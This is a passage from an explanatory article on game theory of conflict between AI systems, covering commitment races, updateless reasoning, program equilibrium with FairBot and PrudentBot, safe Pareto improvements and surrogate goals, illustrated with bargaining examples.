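| Solution | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If Anna follows the second solution and Ben the first, each sees the other's idea of fairness as bullying. If both have committed to punishing bullying at any cost, they end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

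Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. If someone demands $6 of the $10, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander would get less on average than the $5 he considers fair. Committing earlier wouldn't help the demander, because Yudkowsky doesn't treat an early commitment as a reason to give more. In the last example, Anna could follow this rule and accept Ben's proposal about two thirds of the time. The two of them would lose a third of the gains on average, but they wouldn't be locked into a conflict.

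Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less confident that a solution exists. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, and Dai said he didn't know how to turn this into a general theory of decisions. He thought it was also plausible that everyone would simply try to win the race as cleverly as they could.

An example from Arbital supports Wei Dai's doubts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the button that lowers both players' payoffs by 100, an opponent could simulate a policy-level agent's choice of policy and press the button unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. An agent following the decision rule as Arbital states it would search through the policies, find that unconditional cooperation gives the best result, and give in. According to Arbital, a sound agent should refuse, but proving that agents of this kind would settle on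 refusing remains an open problem.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has researched conflict between AI systems, argued in 2023 that being updateless doesn't remove the coordination problem. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a rule for dividing $10 before learning the other's.

| | Ben insists on $6 | Ben will settle for $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna insists on $6** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Anna will settle for $4** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

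This is Chicken again, with policies instead of actions. If Anna expects Ben to insist, her best policy is to settle, and if she expects him to settle, it is to insist. Under policy-level reasoning she should choose the best rule, but she still has to guess Ben's. DiGiovanni also pointed out that a causal agent can commit if it has the means. Its disadvantage is that it has to act before the other side has committed, while a policy-level agent can behave as if it had bound itself earlier.

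Making AI systems more transparent could help or harm. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a country that monitors another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished and so avoid making an incompatible commitment. But a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen, so transparency also makes dangerous commitments more useful.

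### Programs that respond to each other

If two AI systems can read each other's code, each can make its commitment depend on the other's. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for an equilibrium between players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else, but any difference between the two copies, even a comma, would make both defect.

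Arbital describes a less fragile program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written differently. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the proofs exist, so the programs don't wait forever for each other's decision. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with anyone, although it would gain more by defecting. A later program, PrudentBot, defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

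A causal agent playing against FairBot would defect, because it can't change what FairBot has already decided. But if its owner chooses a program before FairBot runs, the program is a commitment that FairBot responds to, so causal reasoning favours one that will provably cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, such a program gets its owner 3, while one that defects gets 2.

Conditional programs can also reduce the damage from a clash, but this can leave both players worse off because they become less careful to avoid one. Suppose Anna and Ben both add a clause to their programs saying that if both insist on $6, they will take $3 each and throw the remaining $4 away. Settling for $4 is still the best response to someone who insists. In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each insists 20% of the time, they clash 4% of the time and each expects $4.80. With the clause, each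 insists half the time, they clash 25% of the time and each expects only $4.50.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to avoid this, called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the agents would have done without it. In the example, each program would first work out whether it would have insisted if a clash meant getting nothing. The clause applies only if both would have insisted. The programs still clash 4% of the time, but each side's expected payoff is $4.92 instead of $4.80. This requires each side to be sure that the other's program chooses as if the clause didn't exist.

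Clifton describes a similar idea for wars, based on work by the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. If they agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, fighting gives them expected payoffs of 40 and 20. They could instead assign the territory by a lottery with the same odds and expect 60 and 40. But if war cost each country 50, the second would rather surrender than fight, and the first would get 100. A lottery would give the second country a reason to contest the territory, and the first country's expected payoff would fall to 60. Replacing war with a lottery is safe only if the second country still surrenders whenever it would have done so before.

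In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied programs that can renegotiate after a clash. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player does best to allow some renegotiation. This guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing, and they proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more. In Anna and Ben's original game of Chicken, the guaranteed payoff is −1 each, compared with −10 each in a crash. But if the players are dividing $10 and one of them could end up with all of it, the guaranteed payoff is only $0.

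The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. Clifton's earlier agenda for the group included a related idea, surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. The idea is to give an AI an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten that goal instead.

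In the blackmail example, the owner could make the AI dislike the deletion of a worthless file as much as the publication of the secret. An enemy who threatened to delete the file would get the same 10 bitcoins, and if he carried out the threat, the owner would lose nothing of value. But carrying it out would cost the enemy nothing either, so the threat would be worth making even if the AI would probably refuse. When he threatened to publish the secret, a refusal would cost him 100 bitcoins, so he needed to be 91% sure that the AI would pay. To avoid attracting more threats, the AI would have to pay only when it would have paid to protect the secret, and ignore threats that the enemy would not have dared to make against the secret.
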